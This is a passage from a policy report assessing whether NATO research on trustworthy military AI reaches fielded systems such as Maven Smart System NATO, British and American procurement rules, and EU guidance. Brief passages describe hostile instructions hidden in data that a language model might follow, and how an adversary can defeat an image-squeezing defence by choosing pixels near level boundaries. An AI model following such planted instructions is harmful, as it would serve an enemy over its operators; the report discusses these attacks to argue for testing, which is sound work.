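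For planning, David described a digital twin, a simulation that the software updates with live data so that commanders can try out a decision before making it. The simulation depends on assumptions about what the enemy will do. Testers can compare its forecasts with what happens. Of 50 outcomes it rates 80% likely, about 40 should happen, and if only 25 do, the simulation is overconfident.

NATO rarely fights, so most of those events will have to come from exercises. The Joint Warfare Centre (2026) builds tools on the platform to write the list of incidents that drives an exercise. Its commander, Major General Ruprecht von Butler, said that in Steadfast Deterrence 2026 the Centre tested functions to automate both this scripting and the opposing forces' responses. If the same software also predicts the enemy's moves, a headquarters may do well only because the software helped to write them.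 Having people play the enemy in some runs would expose this.

#### Keeping data out of targeting

One safeguard in MSS NATO uses tags on images rather than a learned model. A nation may share a commercial satellite image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's chief of AI, told SIGNAL Media that a tag can stop such an image from appearing in targeting workflows, so staff cannot use it there by mistake.

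Engineers can verify a rule like this far more completely than they can verify a detector. With 20 kinds of tag and 50 applications, there would be 1,000 combinations, and a program could test them all overnight. Cases the rule doesn't cover are harder. Someone may forget to add the tag, or an analyst may use the image to locate a building and then enter the coordinates as a new, untagged record.

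### Test evidence and the search for STO findings

For each function, the table compares the evidence a careful buyer would want with what NCIA, SHAPE, Task Force Maven and Palantir have disclosed in the announcements and interviews described above.

| Function | Evidence a buyer would want | What the organisations have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Combining reports | Tests with duplicate, late and contradictory reports; proof that users can find the source of each item | A description of data lineage |
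| Detecting objects | Detection and false-alarm rates for each sensor and type of weather, and under deliberate attack | The name of one supplier |
| Answering with language models | The share of claims that the sources support; tests with planted instructions, for each model version | The names of two developers |
| Warning and planning | Forecasts scored against later events, with people playing the enemy | The use of the software in exercises |
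| Keeping data out of targeting | A test of every tag in every application, and of records that staff derive from tagged images | A description of the tags |

None of these accounts includes an error rate, a list of test conditions or a pass mark. SHAPE states that NATO tested the platform extensively in the year to June 2026, including in several exercises, and there is no reason to doubt it. That testing will have exposed many ordinary faults, but readers outside NATO cannot tell whether anyone measured performance in bad weather or against a deceptive enemy. US test results would not substitute for NATO's own, because American forces use the software with different data, models and applications.

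MSS NATO has received one formal approval, from NATO's Security Accreditation Board, which cleared it to operate on the alliance's classified network. David said that this gave NATO full authority to use it for "exercises, missions and activities". The known accreditation requirements protect data but do not test whether the system's answers are right, so a headquarters can have full authority to use an image detector without having seen its error rate.

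The same accounts do not mention the STO or a DARB review. SHAPE quoted Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, formerly NATO's assistant secretary general for innovation, a post whose holder co-chairs the DARB. He welcomed the June milestone and spoke of secure data sharing, common standards and trust, but did not mention a review. NCIA would have had to comply with the certification standard that NATO announced for 2023, but there is no public record that the DARB finished it.

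This silence is weak evidence of non-use, because a review of classified software could easily have happened without a press release. NCIA's letter also refers to a set of requirements that the software met. NATO has not published them, and one could be a robustness threshold from an STO group.

MSS NATO is a fielded system, since thousands of staff use it in their real work. There is no public evidence that any STO finding on explainability, robustness or verification contributed to it, so it does not raise those findings above level 0. A finding could still have reached level 3 or 4 without this being made public.

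The software does follow some NATO standards. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that David posted in June 2026 that the software complies with STANAG 4774 and STANAG 4778. These agreements cover the format of security labels and how systems attach them to data. If David is right, standards of this kind have reached level 4. Like the JANUS underwater signal, they are conventions, and engineers can quickly check whether a system follows them. NATO bought the software quickly, but it could evidently still accommodate standards that were already finished and easy to test.

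### Maven in the Iran war

The US armed forces run a Maven installation separate from NATO's, and its record in the 2026 war with Iran is disputed. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. AFCEA cites reports that it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit a primary school in Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts the toll at an estimated 120 children, and Klare's article at more than 170 people, mostly students. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that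 new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Later reports were more specific. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, investigators found that staff had missed an analyst's note about changes at the site and that military systems did not exchange data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. In July, The New Arab also reported growing calls for Washington to release its investigation's findings.

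NATO officers have cited the American record in Maven's favour. Lubecke told SIGNAL Media that Maven had a "combat-proven track record" of connecting forces around the world. That record is fair evidence that the software can link systems and that soldiers can operate it in a war, but it does not show how often NATO's applications are wrong. For the same reason, the Minab strike does not show that NATO's installation is unsafe.

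The reported causes suggest a test that NATO could run on its own system. Testers could plant 50 outdated records, such as one for a barracks that has since become a clinic, and count how many reach a list of proposed targets without a warning. Even if none did, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, because the 95% upper confidence limit is roughly 3/*n* when *n* tries produce no failures. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 records with no failures. The planted records should also resemble real outdated ones, since software that catches a missing date may not catch a wrong one.

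### The case for speed and the case for checking

NATO's commanders want the software mainly because it saves time. Lubecke argued that some of the world's most experienced soldiers now serve hostile countries and have learned to fight with autonomous weapons. Lubecke also argued that tanks and aircraft improved between the world wars, but radio made the real difference by letting crews coordinate, and that data links should now do the same for machines. Systems would exchange data directly, and "the human can only get involved when they have to", but humans would keep enough control to change the course of a battle that is going badly.

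A simple model shows why commanders care. Suppose that mobile missile launchers stay at a site for two hours on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that a launcher is still there after *t* hours is:

e^(−*t*/2)

The chance is about 5% after six hours of manual planning and about 85% after 20 minutes with good software. Suppose staff receive 100 proposed sites, of which 80 hold launchers and 20 are civilian buildings. A 15-minute check identifies 15 of the 20 civilian buildings and never rejects a real launcher. Manual planning identifies the same 15.

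| Method | Launchers destroyed | Civilian buildings struck |
|---|---|---|
| Manual planning, 6 hours | 4 | 5 |
| Software without a check, 20 minutes | 68 | 20 |
| Software with a check, 35 minutes | 60 | 5 |

With these figures, nearly all the benefit of speed comes from replacing the six-hour process, and the check reduces that benefit only slightly. The result depends on how fast the enemy moves. If launchers stayed for only ten minutes on average, the check would cut the number destroyed from 11 to 2. A commander would then have a strong military reason to skip the check, and would depend much more on tests done before the war.

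Lubecke's view could be reconciled with the STO's work on human control. HFM-330 argued that when people cannot intervene in time, they can exercise much of their control in advance, through settings and limits. By that reasoning, a system that leaves people out of fast decisions needs more testing beforehand than one that waits for their approval. The published accounts of MSS NATO do not describe adding tests in exchange for less human involvement.

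Public criticism of the purchase has focused on dependence on an American company. AFCEA reported that France tested its own command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise in June 2026, and that General Patrick Justel of the French Army staff asked whether to "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions. The Dutch House of Representatives called for an alternative to Palantir within two years. European worries grew in October after disruptions to Ukraine's access to Starshield, a military satellite service, and Palantir responded that it has no way to shut off NATO's system, according to Euronews' *Palantir vows NATO AI system has no ‘kill switch’ after Starlink row* (2026).

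David considers much of the criticism misinformation. David told SIGNAL Media that NATO owns its data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update. Fiona Bradley of Palantir added that NATO staff operate the system and that Palantir does not own its customers' data. These statements address the fear that a company could take the data or switch the system off. They are less reassuring about the longer term, because suppliers would no longer repair the software if NATO stopped buying updates.

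Control over updates also matters for trustworthy AI, although neither side has emphasized it in public. If NATO decides when a new version goes live, it can keep the old version running while it tests the new one, and refuse the new one if it does worse in fog. A buyer that had to accept each update on the supplier's schedule could not do this, even if it owned the data.

The task force prefers to learn by using the software. David told SIGNAL Media that soldiers should get into the field and start "just breaking things and playing with things". The Joint Warfare Centre gives users working examples of new tools within days, and has found that their feedback helps it decide where AI can speed up the work and where people still do it better. This approach is riskier for targeting, where users may learn of a mistake only after acting on it, than for writing military exercises, where a bad suggestion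 wastes a few minutes.

Users have also started to build their own applications. By June 2026 there were around 50, and the task force had eight members. David expected hundreds of builders by the end of the year, and the task force planned to double in size. Testing 50 applications with 200 questions each would require 10,000 questions with known answers. At ten minutes each, writing them would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Running them all on three language models at ten seconds an answer would take less than four days of computer time, and NATO could reuse the questions each time it changed a model.

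A team of eight would struggle to spare that year, but a team of 16 backed by NCIA's engineers probably could. The builders know what each application is for, so they could write some of the test questions. Others should write the rest, because a builder who overlooked a problem in the application is likely to overlook it again in the test.

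## National rules and purchases, 2022 to 2026

National governments buy most of the weapons and sensors in allied service, so they have many more chances than NCIA to turn research findings into working equipment. For trustworthy AI to reach troops this way, a rule must require evidence, a contract must apply the rule to a particular product, and the version that troops use must pass. Each of these steps can happen without the next. An army could have an excellent rule about testing in fog but buy the vehicle detector described earlier under a contract that omits the test. Or the contract could include the test and the detector could fail it, but the army could accept the detector anyway because a war had begun.

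### The institutes behind the robustness paper

The prize-winning STO paper *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* came from researchers at several national institutes, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) in Britain, FFI in Norway, FOI in Sweden and NLR in the Netherlands. These four also do research for their own governments, which gives the paper a possible route into national rules.

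The link from research to national rules and purchases is easiest to trace in Britain, where Dstl's work appears in several places around the defence ministry's AI rules. No known public rule, test guide or contract in Norway, Sweden or the Netherlands refers to the paper. This is weak evidence that the paper went unused there, because defence research institutes give much of their advice to ministries in private.

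### Britain's directive on dependable AI

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to everyone in the ministry who researches, buys, tests or uses AI. It distinguishes what staff "must" do, which is compulsory, from what they "should" do, which is not. Its scope includes planning tools, language models for personnel work and software that recognises objects for surveillance, which would include the vehicle detector. It excludes search engines and low-risk office tools.

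#### What a project has to show

A team buying the detector would start by taking legal advice and assessing the ethical risks. It would have to define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the detector is supposed to work, and set performance targets. The developers would need one set of images for training and another for their own tests. A separate team would then check the detector on a third set.

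These checks must cover the whole domain, including its edges and realistic rare cases. The team must also show that the detector behaves safely outside the domain. If engineers retrain it, they must test both the old behaviour and the new. Once it is in service, its users must monitor its performance, watch for conditions it was not designed for, and withdraw it if it behaves unacceptably.

These requirements are compulsory, and many match what STO researchers recommend. But the directive gives no numbers. It requires confidence in proportion to the risk of failure and leaves the project to decide what that means, so two teams could both claim to comply after very different amounts of testing. By the arithmetic used earlier for outdated target records, about 30 test images without a miss would support a detection rate of at least 90%, and about 300 would support a rate of at least 99%.

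The directive also allows for targets that are "globally at least equivalent" to those of the people or software that the AI replaces. If "globally" means overall, an AI could meet such a target while performing worse than what it replaces in some conditions. In an invented example, human analysts find 88% of vehicles in clear images and 75% in fog, while the detector finds 95% and 70%. With fog in one image out of five, the detector finds 90% overall and the analysts 85.4%. The analysts would find more overall if more than about 58% of the images had fog. The requirement to test across the whole domain should expose this weakness, provided that someone reads the scores for each condition.

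The rules are less strict about explainability than about testing. The project must work out how much each group of people needs to understand, but designers only "should" make the model interpretable. The Ministry of Defence accepts that nobody may be able to explain a particular decision by a machine-learning system, and relies on tests to establish the overall risk. This is a sensible priority, because a well-tested detector without explanations is more useful than a poor one with them. Without explanations, however, analysts may never learn that the detector relies on shadows.

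#### Who signs

Who approves a project depends on its ethical risk rating. Projects rated critical or severe go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. Those rated major go to a body that oversees the whole ministry, such as its investment committee. The organisation running the project, such as the Army, can approve those rated moderate or minor. Each organisation must also appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Its board must send the ministry's leadership an annual statement of assurance, supported by evidence that auditors can check.

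The rating is based on the risk that remains when safeguards work as intended. A team might rate its detector as a major risk, add a rule that an analyst checks every label, and lower the rating to moderate, which would keep approval within the Army. But checking labels does not reveal vehicles the detector missed, so that risk would remain. The rating system works only if somebody tests the safeguards as carefully as the software. The ministry's policy gives special attention to AI used in weapons, where this mistake matters most, which should make it less likely there.

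A project that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it after assessing and managing the extra risk. But the directive forbids the use of AI where the remaining uncertainty about a system is too great.

#### From the directive to contracts

Ministry teams must require their suppliers to show competence that matches the product's intended use. Suppliers that build on other companies' software must also make a convincing case that this software does not undermine confidence in the finished product. Contracts "should" cover access to data, algorithms and models throughout the product's life. Without that access, an army may struggle to retrain a detector or find out why it fails.

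Parts of the Ministry of Defence appear to have begun applying the rule quickly. *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) describes the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency as among the frontrunners, several months before the current version of the directive. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for AI developers and suppliers. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it gives suppliers an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects.

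The fullest account of progress is the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which draws on statements from the responsible-AI officers. All 17 organisations it lists had nominated such an officer. More than half of the ministry's organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training, and some had adapted the central assurance framework to their own work. But the ministry called its implementation "formative", and the officers said their biggest problem was a shortage of qualified people. They also said contract terms urgently needed to be more consistent.

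The complaint about contracts suggests that buyers were applying the directive inconsistently a year after it appeared. One organisation could have copied every requirement into a contract while another wrote something vaguer.

In its account, the ministry does not name any system that passed. JSP 936 rules out a public list of compliant systems, on the grounds that compliance depends on how a system works rather than what it does. That is a fair reason not to approve "vehicle detectors" as a class, but a weaker one for not confirming that version 4 of a particular detector met the requirements. Secrecy might be a good reason. The responsible-AI officers cannot provide that confirmation, because their job is to make sure assurance happens, not to test or certify systems.

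The directive's cover note calls it an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. One of those tools, a guide to assessing ethical risk, is in part 2. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of training cards, describes part 2 as unavailable to the public, so outsiders can read the requirement to assess risk but not the ministry's method for doing it.

#### Where the directive's ideas came from

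*Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) describes how the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a civilian government body, worked with the defence ministry to develop Britain's own principles. JSP 936 describes them as closely aligned with NATO's, which were published eight months earlier. British officials may have borrowed from NATO, but Britain also helped to agree NATO's principles, so the influence could have run in either direction.

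JSP 936 cites one piece of NATO research, a 2020 report on science and technology trends to 2040. It gives the ministry's own definition of autonomy and then quotes the report's, and it cites the report again on the advantages of combining people and machines. This puts the report at level 1 on the uptake scale. Neither passage uses a finding about explainability, robustness or verification, so NATO's findings on those subjects stay at level 0.

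The rest of the reference list is mostly domestic, and nine of its 13 entries are the ministry's own documents. Because the directive cites so little outside work, it could easily have used an STO finding without acknowledging it. The directive names the director general who signed its foreword but not its drafters, so it is impossible to check whether any of them also wrote the robustness paper.

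One footnote does show research entering the directive. The ministry recommends that training data be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and the footnote credits these four properties to a 2021 survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson. Rob Ashmore worked at Dstl, and the other two at the University of York. The footnote lets anyone trace their finding to level 2, where it is a recommendation rather than a requirement. But they published it in a civilian computing journal, not through NATO.

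The directive calls for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase that was already in British policy in 2022. Almost the same phrase appears in the title of Dstl's paper for the STO symposium on human control, but the similarity is not clear evidence that NATO influenced the directive. The STO did not publish the HFM-330 group's report on human control until December 2025, more than a year after JSP 936. British members could have brought ideas home from the group's meetings, but it is at least as likely that they took their ministry's phrase to NATO.

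The ministry did expect to use one NATO product, saying that results from the DARB, NATO's AI review board, would inform part 2 and later versions of part 1. But in November 2024 it still described the board as developing the certification standard due in 2023, so there was no standard yet to adopt.

### American testing policy before and after January 2026

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, about 20 months before NATO did. The two sets overlap heavily, and NATO has acknowledged drawing on its members' approaches, so the influence probably ran mostly from the United States to NATO.

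GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by Congress's audit office, describes what followed. A 2022 plan set out 64 lines of work to put the principles into practice, including developing tools and processes for each stage of a system's life. The Chief Digital and AI Office wrote guidance, which the armed services and defence agencies were to carry out. In 2023 the office released a toolkit of questions for project teams, and the Pentagon updated its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires realistic testing. The stated aim of responsible AI was to speed up adoption, on the theory that soldiers would use systems sooner if they had good reason to trust them.

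Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the oversight office had filled only three of its ten posts for responsible AI by February 2026. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI that month. The services do most of the work themselves, but three people could not have examined many of those systems closely.

#### The January memo

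In a strategy signed on 9 January, the Department of War (2026) listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting and security approvals. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by law. The department asks officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later said that the department now treated barriers such as testing as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

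Britain and the United States both let projects depart from their rules. A British team that cannot meet a requirement must assess and manage the extra risk, but the American strategy does not attach that condition to the board's waivers. The board could therefore waive a requirement for a robustness test without anyone having to assess the risk of skipping it.

Under the strategy, a main criterion for buying AI models is also that the newest ones reach users within 30 days of public release. Delay can keep a better model from the units that need it. If a new detector finds 85% of vehicles in fog and the old one finds 70%, a unit that passes 50 vehicles a day in fog would miss 450 more during a 60-day delay. This reasoning depends on the new model being better everywhere, which engineers can check fairly well in 30 days by running both models on a large stored set of images. They would struggle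 to repeat a trial with serving operators for every release, so the deadline would probably weaken tests of human control more than tests of accuracy.

The board cannot waive tests that the law requires. American law requires operational tests of major weapons programmes before full production, and the defence act for 2026 added binding requirements for AI security and for teams to assess models, as Courtney explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. But the directive on autonomous weapons is departmental policy, so the board could in principle waive parts of it. Neither the January strategy nor Air University's account of the speech names a test that the board has waived.

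#### What American buyers ask for

The meaning of "responsible AI" has also changed. The January strategy's passage on it covers models that give objective answers and contracts that permit "any lawful use". In October 2026 the Pentagon issued purchasing guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). President Trump had ordered federal agencies to buy models with these qualities 15 months earlier, in July 2025.

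Factual accuracy is worth buying, but a language model could answer factual questions reliably and still follow an instruction that an enemy had hidden in its data. The order quickly became guidance, which shows that the Pentagon can change what its buyers ask for when its leaders care enough. It could presumably have them ask for robustness too.

Nobody seems to know how often American contracts have required trustworthiness tests. In a separate review of AI purchases by federal agencies, GAO found that the Defense Department was not prepared to collect lessons from them because its policies did not require it to. Those lessons could have included which contract terms on testing worked well. Some Pentagon contracts may therefore contain good clauses that buyers in other offices have never seen.

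US Central Command used the language model Claude through Maven in the Iran war, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). This use does not show that the model passed a test. No known public record shows a named American system passing a test taken from STO research, or a contract requiring one. The findings remain at level 0 on public evidence, though classified test plans could show otherwise.

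### A French method and a Dutch survey

French industry has published an assurance method, but no public document names a military system that has passed it. *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle* (2026), from the defence and aerospace company Thales, sets out how to design, build and deploy AI for critical systems. Thales also helped found Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI, and co-chairs with Airbus a European working group on certifying AI in aviation.

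In Thales' *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems*, Fateh Kaakai, who helped write the method, tells passengers that they can board an aircraft with AI because a framework guarantees its safe integration. A framework cannot guarantee this by itself. Passengers also need to know that engineers followed it on their aircraft and that the software passed. A military buyer should ask for the same evidence about a radar or a drone, particularly because Thales sells the products that its method would assess.

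The Dutch example is closer to research. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a survey by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues for the applied research institute TNO, reviews ways to protect machine learning from deliberate attack. It covers five kinds of attack, from corrupting the training data to copying the finished model. It includes no tests of the defences in practical applications, so a buyer could use it to decide which defences to try but not which to accept.

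Such a buyer would still have a lot to find out about feature squeezing, one of the defences. It reduces the number of colours or brightness levels in an image before the image reaches the detector. With 8 levels of brightness instead of 256, each new level covers 32 old ones. If an enemy changes a pixel's brightness by 5, the pixel moves to another level only about 16% of the time, and otherwise squeezing removes the change. But an enemy who knows about the squeezing can pick pixels close to a boundary between levels, where squeezing enlarges a small change.

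Brink and colleagues also warn that defences which transform the input can discard useful information and make the output harder to explain. A contract that requires both robustness and explainability therefore has to specify that both are tested on the same version of the product. Otherwise the supplier could switch the defence on for the robustness test and off for the explainability test.

### The European Defence Agency's properties and metrics

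The European Defence Agency (EDA), a European Union body, proposes a process for acquiring AI in its white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*. A separate annex lists properties a defence buyer should look for, such as robustness and explainability, and gives a definition and, where possible, a way to measure each.

The metrics vary a great deal in quality. Availability has a formula:

availability = average time to failure / (average time to failure + average time to recovery)

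A detector that runs for 200 hours between failures and takes 2 hours to repair is available 99% of the time. This figure is easy to put in a contract, but it counts only time out of service, so a detector that never crashes would score 100% even if it missed every vehicle in fog.

To assess explainability, the European Defence Agency suggests measuring how relevant an explanation is to a fixed list of typical questions. An explanation can score well on this measure by addressing the right subject, even if it is false. For example, if a detector relied on a vehicle's shadow but the explanation cited its wheels, the explanation would still be relevant to the question "Why did you label this a vehicle?"

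The entry for robustness recommends introducing errors and simulating attacks, but doesn't specify how large the attacks should be or what score counts as a pass. For several other properties, including autonomy and certification, the metric is "None". Writing "None" is more honest than inventing a number, but it gives the buyer nothing to test.

The EDA's definition of robustness also differs from the British one, which could affect a purchase. The EDA expects a system to keep its intended level of performance "under any circumstances", while JSP 936 defines robustness as handling inputs outside the intended design and responding appropriately. In fog, a vehicle detector designed for clear daylight might pass in Britain by warning the operator that the image was unusable, but under the EDA's definition it would have to keep finding vehicles. Two allies could both report that the same product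 had been tested for robustness and disagree about whether it passed.

#### Who wrote it, and who uses it

The white paper has 16 authors. Ten work for companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA. Three work for the Italian and Romanian defence ministries, two for universities and one for the EDA. Another 16 people contributed, including researchers from TNO and the German aerospace centre DLR. None of the 32 comes from Dstl, FFI, FOI or NLR. The absence of Dstl and FFI is not surprising, because Britain and Norway are outside the EU, but FOI and NLR could have taken part more easily.

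The EDA took the document's definition of governability, the ability to control a system and switch it off, from NATO's principles of responsible use. The definition of robustness comes from an ISO standard that the STO robustness paper also uses. Because both robustness definitions come from this civilian standard, their similarity does not show that the EDA followed the STO.

EU defence ministries approved the white paper in December 2024, but this did not oblige them to use it. The European Defence Agency offers it as "food for thought" and a reference for future research, and plans a more detailed second version. Members of the working group wrote it mainly as volunteers. There is no public record of a purchase that has used its properties or metrics. Volunteers from industry may well use them at work, which would help their employers' products but would not appear in any contract.

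### Uptake in each country

The level in the last column refers to STO findings on explainability, robustness and verification. As before, a zero means only that no use is documented.

| Country or body | Does a rule exist? | Did a contract apply it? | Did a fielded system pass? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes, a compulsory directive | Probably in part, but no public contract shows it | None named | 0 |
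| United States | Yes, but a board can waive what the law does not require | No public record for responsible-AI tests | None named | 0 |
| France | A supplier's method, not a state rule | No public record | None named | 0 |
| Netherlands | No known rule that uses the research | No public record | None named | 0 |
| Norway and Sweden | No known rule that uses the research | No public record | None named | 0 |
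| EDA | Advice to ministries only | No public record | None named | 0 |

A defender of the STO could object that these zeros are a poor measure of its work. The nations pay for the research and lend the researchers partly to improve their own equipment. If a Dstl scientist learns something about robustness in a NATO group and uses it to advise the British Army, the research has served that purpose, even if the Army's documents don't mention the STO. On this view, Dstl's involvement in both the NATO paper and Britain's assurance work is a sign of success.

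The objection is right about the aim, and it is a good reason not to treat the zeros as proof of failure. But the presence of the same institute, or even the same person, on both sides is poor evidence of influence, because a country has only so many specialists. Suppose that a laboratory employs 30 people who work on AI assurance, and 6 of them helped to write a NATO paper. If the ministry picks 5 of the 30 at random to help draft a directive, the chance that at least one is a NATO author is:

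1 − (24 × 23 × 22 × 21 × 20) / (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) ≈ 0.70

The overlap would occur 70% of the time even if nobody used the paper. If using the paper always produced an overlap, finding one would raise the estimated probability that the paper had an influence from 50% to only about 59%.

Kaakai co-wrote both the EDA white paper and the Thales method. A shared author alone would be weak evidence of a common method, but the EDA's chapter on testing describes an "AI Trustworthy Engineering Lifecycle" and an "end-to-end" life cycle, and Thales later used nearly the same words as its title. Two groups would be unlikely to choose that wording independently, so the two documents very probably share a method. The wording does not show whether Thales brought it to the EDA or developed it there.

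No comparable match between an STO study of trustworthy AI and a national rule is publicly known. One is most likely to exist in Britain, because Dstl works on both and the ministry's organisations must keep evidence for their annual statements. A British test plan that used the same attack, of the same size, as an STO report would be much stronger evidence of a link than a list of scientists who had worked on both.

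## Explanations for the gap between studies and deployed systems

In the public record, the STO's findings on explainability, robustness and verification are at level 0 on all four routes. At least eight reasons could account for this. Seven would explain why buyers do not use the research. The eighth, secrecy, would mean that some buyers do use it but outsiders cannot tell. Several of these reasons probably apply at once. Where uptake should be highest depends on which of them matter most, so the known cases help to identify those.

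| Proposed reason | What to expect if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Findings come as surveys, not requirements | Findings written as finished specifications travel further |
| Nobody owns or pays for the step after a report | Findings with a permanent sponsor travel further |
| Common funding moves slowly | Fast purchases, and national ones outside common funding, use more research |
| Research takes years and software changes in months | Test methods last, but findings about particular models do not |
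| Suppliers keep models and test data closed | Systems that NATO's own engineers build use more research |
| Methods are immature for large models | Simple image detectors use more research than language models do |
| Buyers do not ask | Published calls and contracts leave the tests out |
| Secrecy hides uptake | Uptake appears in public documents and is missing only from classified ones |

### The common-funding procedure

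Common funding is the money that all allies pay into shared budgets. NATO's *The 2025-2029 Common Funding Resource Plan* lists its sources as a civil budget, a military budget and the NATO Security Investment Programme, which pays for lasting assets such as command systems, airfields and ports. A capability qualifies only if it goes beyond both what already exists and what nations could reasonably provide themselves.

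From 1992 the allies planned these investments in "capability packages". Each package defined a military need, compared it with existing equipment and listed the projects that would meet it. In a performance audit included in *Improving the Governance Aspects of the Common Funded Capability Delivery Process* (NATO, 2016), NATO's auditors calculated how long 66 of the packages would take. The last column below shows where the fog study described earlier could have influenced a purchase.

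| Step | Who acted | Average time | Where the fog study could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the need | NATO's two strategic commands | Not recorded | A commander asks for a detector that works in bad weather |
| Develop the package | The commands, usually led by Allied Command Transformation | Nearly 2 years | The commands write fog into the requirement |
| Approve it | Senior committees, then the allies' ambassadors in the North Atlantic Council | 16 months | A committee sends back a package that omits fog |
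| Plan the projects | NATO's resource staff, an investment committee and the "host nation", which may be an ally or an agency such as NCIA | 18 months | The host nation budgets for test images |
| Carry out the projects | The host nation | 11 years | The host nation puts the test in a contract and runs it |
| Operate the result | Military users | – | Users report missed vehicles |

The whole procedure took about 16 years. NATO expected to deliver 51 of the 66 packages late, by an average of 4.4 years. Technology projects were a particular problem, as 44 of them were more than a year late in agreeing their detailed scope and cost, with an average delay of almost three years.

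A finding could easily go out of date in 16 years, but the design of the procedure was probably a bigger obstacle. Nine of its 14 official milestones were document approvals, and the procedure left out technology development, engineering and user testing, the stages at which a research group's test would be most useful. For most technology packages, staff still spent up to four years collecting requirements, building a prototype and validating it outside the formal procedure. The auditors warned that doing requirement work this way made it harder to plan and fund.

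The commands had also stopped holding the regular reviews in which they could have reconsidered an approved package. On average, approval came a little over three years into the 16-year process. A study published during the remaining four-fifths of that time could not formally change the requirement, although in practice staff often kept refining requirements.

An independent group of experts, chaired by the retired Dutch vice admiral Matthieu Borsboom, reviewed the procedure for NATO (2017). Different bodies were responsible for different phases, and one person the group consulted called NATO's governance a "spaghetti bowl". The experts recommended standard stages with decision gates between them, and said the nations should decide collectively only on the requirement and the investment.

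NATO replaced the packages in 2018. The current procedure has six stages and four gates, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Advanced Target Development for Next NATO Joint Targeting Capability* (2026), a request for information from industry. The main document is now a programme plan. The targeting programme ARTEMIS drew up its plan in the second stage, when staff examine and confirm the best means of delivering a capability, as NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023) explained for another project. The same procedure has to suit very different purchases. In July 2026, for example, the allies approved a programme plan for fuel supplies worth €27 billion, NATO announced.

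Complaints about delay have continued. *NATO's capability development* (Julazadeh, 2025), an Atlantic Council article, described the processes as still slow and cumbersome. In July 2025, the allies approved a procurement policy for all common-funded purchases, meant to help them buy more and buy faster, according to NATO. Before the 2026 Ankara summit, Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's Military Committee, was still calling for a "dramatic increase" in the rate of delivery, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO leaders warn of urgent need to speed up defence capability delivery*.

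### A purchase in six months

The purchase of MSS NATO shows that NATO can move much faster. NCIA bought the software six months after NATO outlined the requirement, and it reached full technical operational capability 15 months later. The average package needed almost five years just to reach the end of planning. These times are not directly comparable, since a package contained several projects, often including buildings, while MSS NATO was one existing product. It is also unclear how many of the usual gates the purchase went through. But NATO did not need new rules to buy quickly, since the purchase came four months before the new procurement policy.

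If slow procurement were the main reason for the gap, MSS NATO should have carried more assurance research with it than older systems did. There is no public evidence that it carried any. This looks like a decisive test, but secrecy weakens it a good deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the purchase had a 60% chance of using an STO finding if slowness was the main obstacle and a 15% chance if something else was. Suppose also that use would leave a public trace one time in ten. The chances of seeing no trace are then:

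- if slowness was the main obstacle: 1 − 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.94
- if something else was: 1 − 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.985

Finding no trace of use should lower a 50% belief in the slowness explanation only to 49%. If use left a trace 80% of the time, the same finding would lower it to 37%.

Three other facts are stronger evidence against slowness as the explanation. First, common funding pays for very little of what allied forces use. In 2016 its military part came to less than 0.3% of allied defence spending. The allies have since raised the ceiling for all common funding to €6.5 billion for 2027, still only about 0.5% of what they spent on defence in 2025. Second, delays at NATO headquarters do not prevent the British Army from requiring a fog test in its own contract. Third, although national procurement can also be slow, the Pentagon's push to get new models to users within 30 days of release came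 with looser testing rules rather than more assurance research.

DIANA is also fast, but its published selection criteria do not name explainability, robustness or verification. Their absence from a public list is much better evidence than a lack of public information about a classified command system.

The third fact is that even MSS NATO, which was bought quickly, complies with two finished NATO standards for security labels, according to the director of its task force. A buyer with six months cannot wait for researchers to turn a survey into a test. Findings therefore go unused either because they become outdated during a slow purchase or because they aren't ready in time for a fast one.

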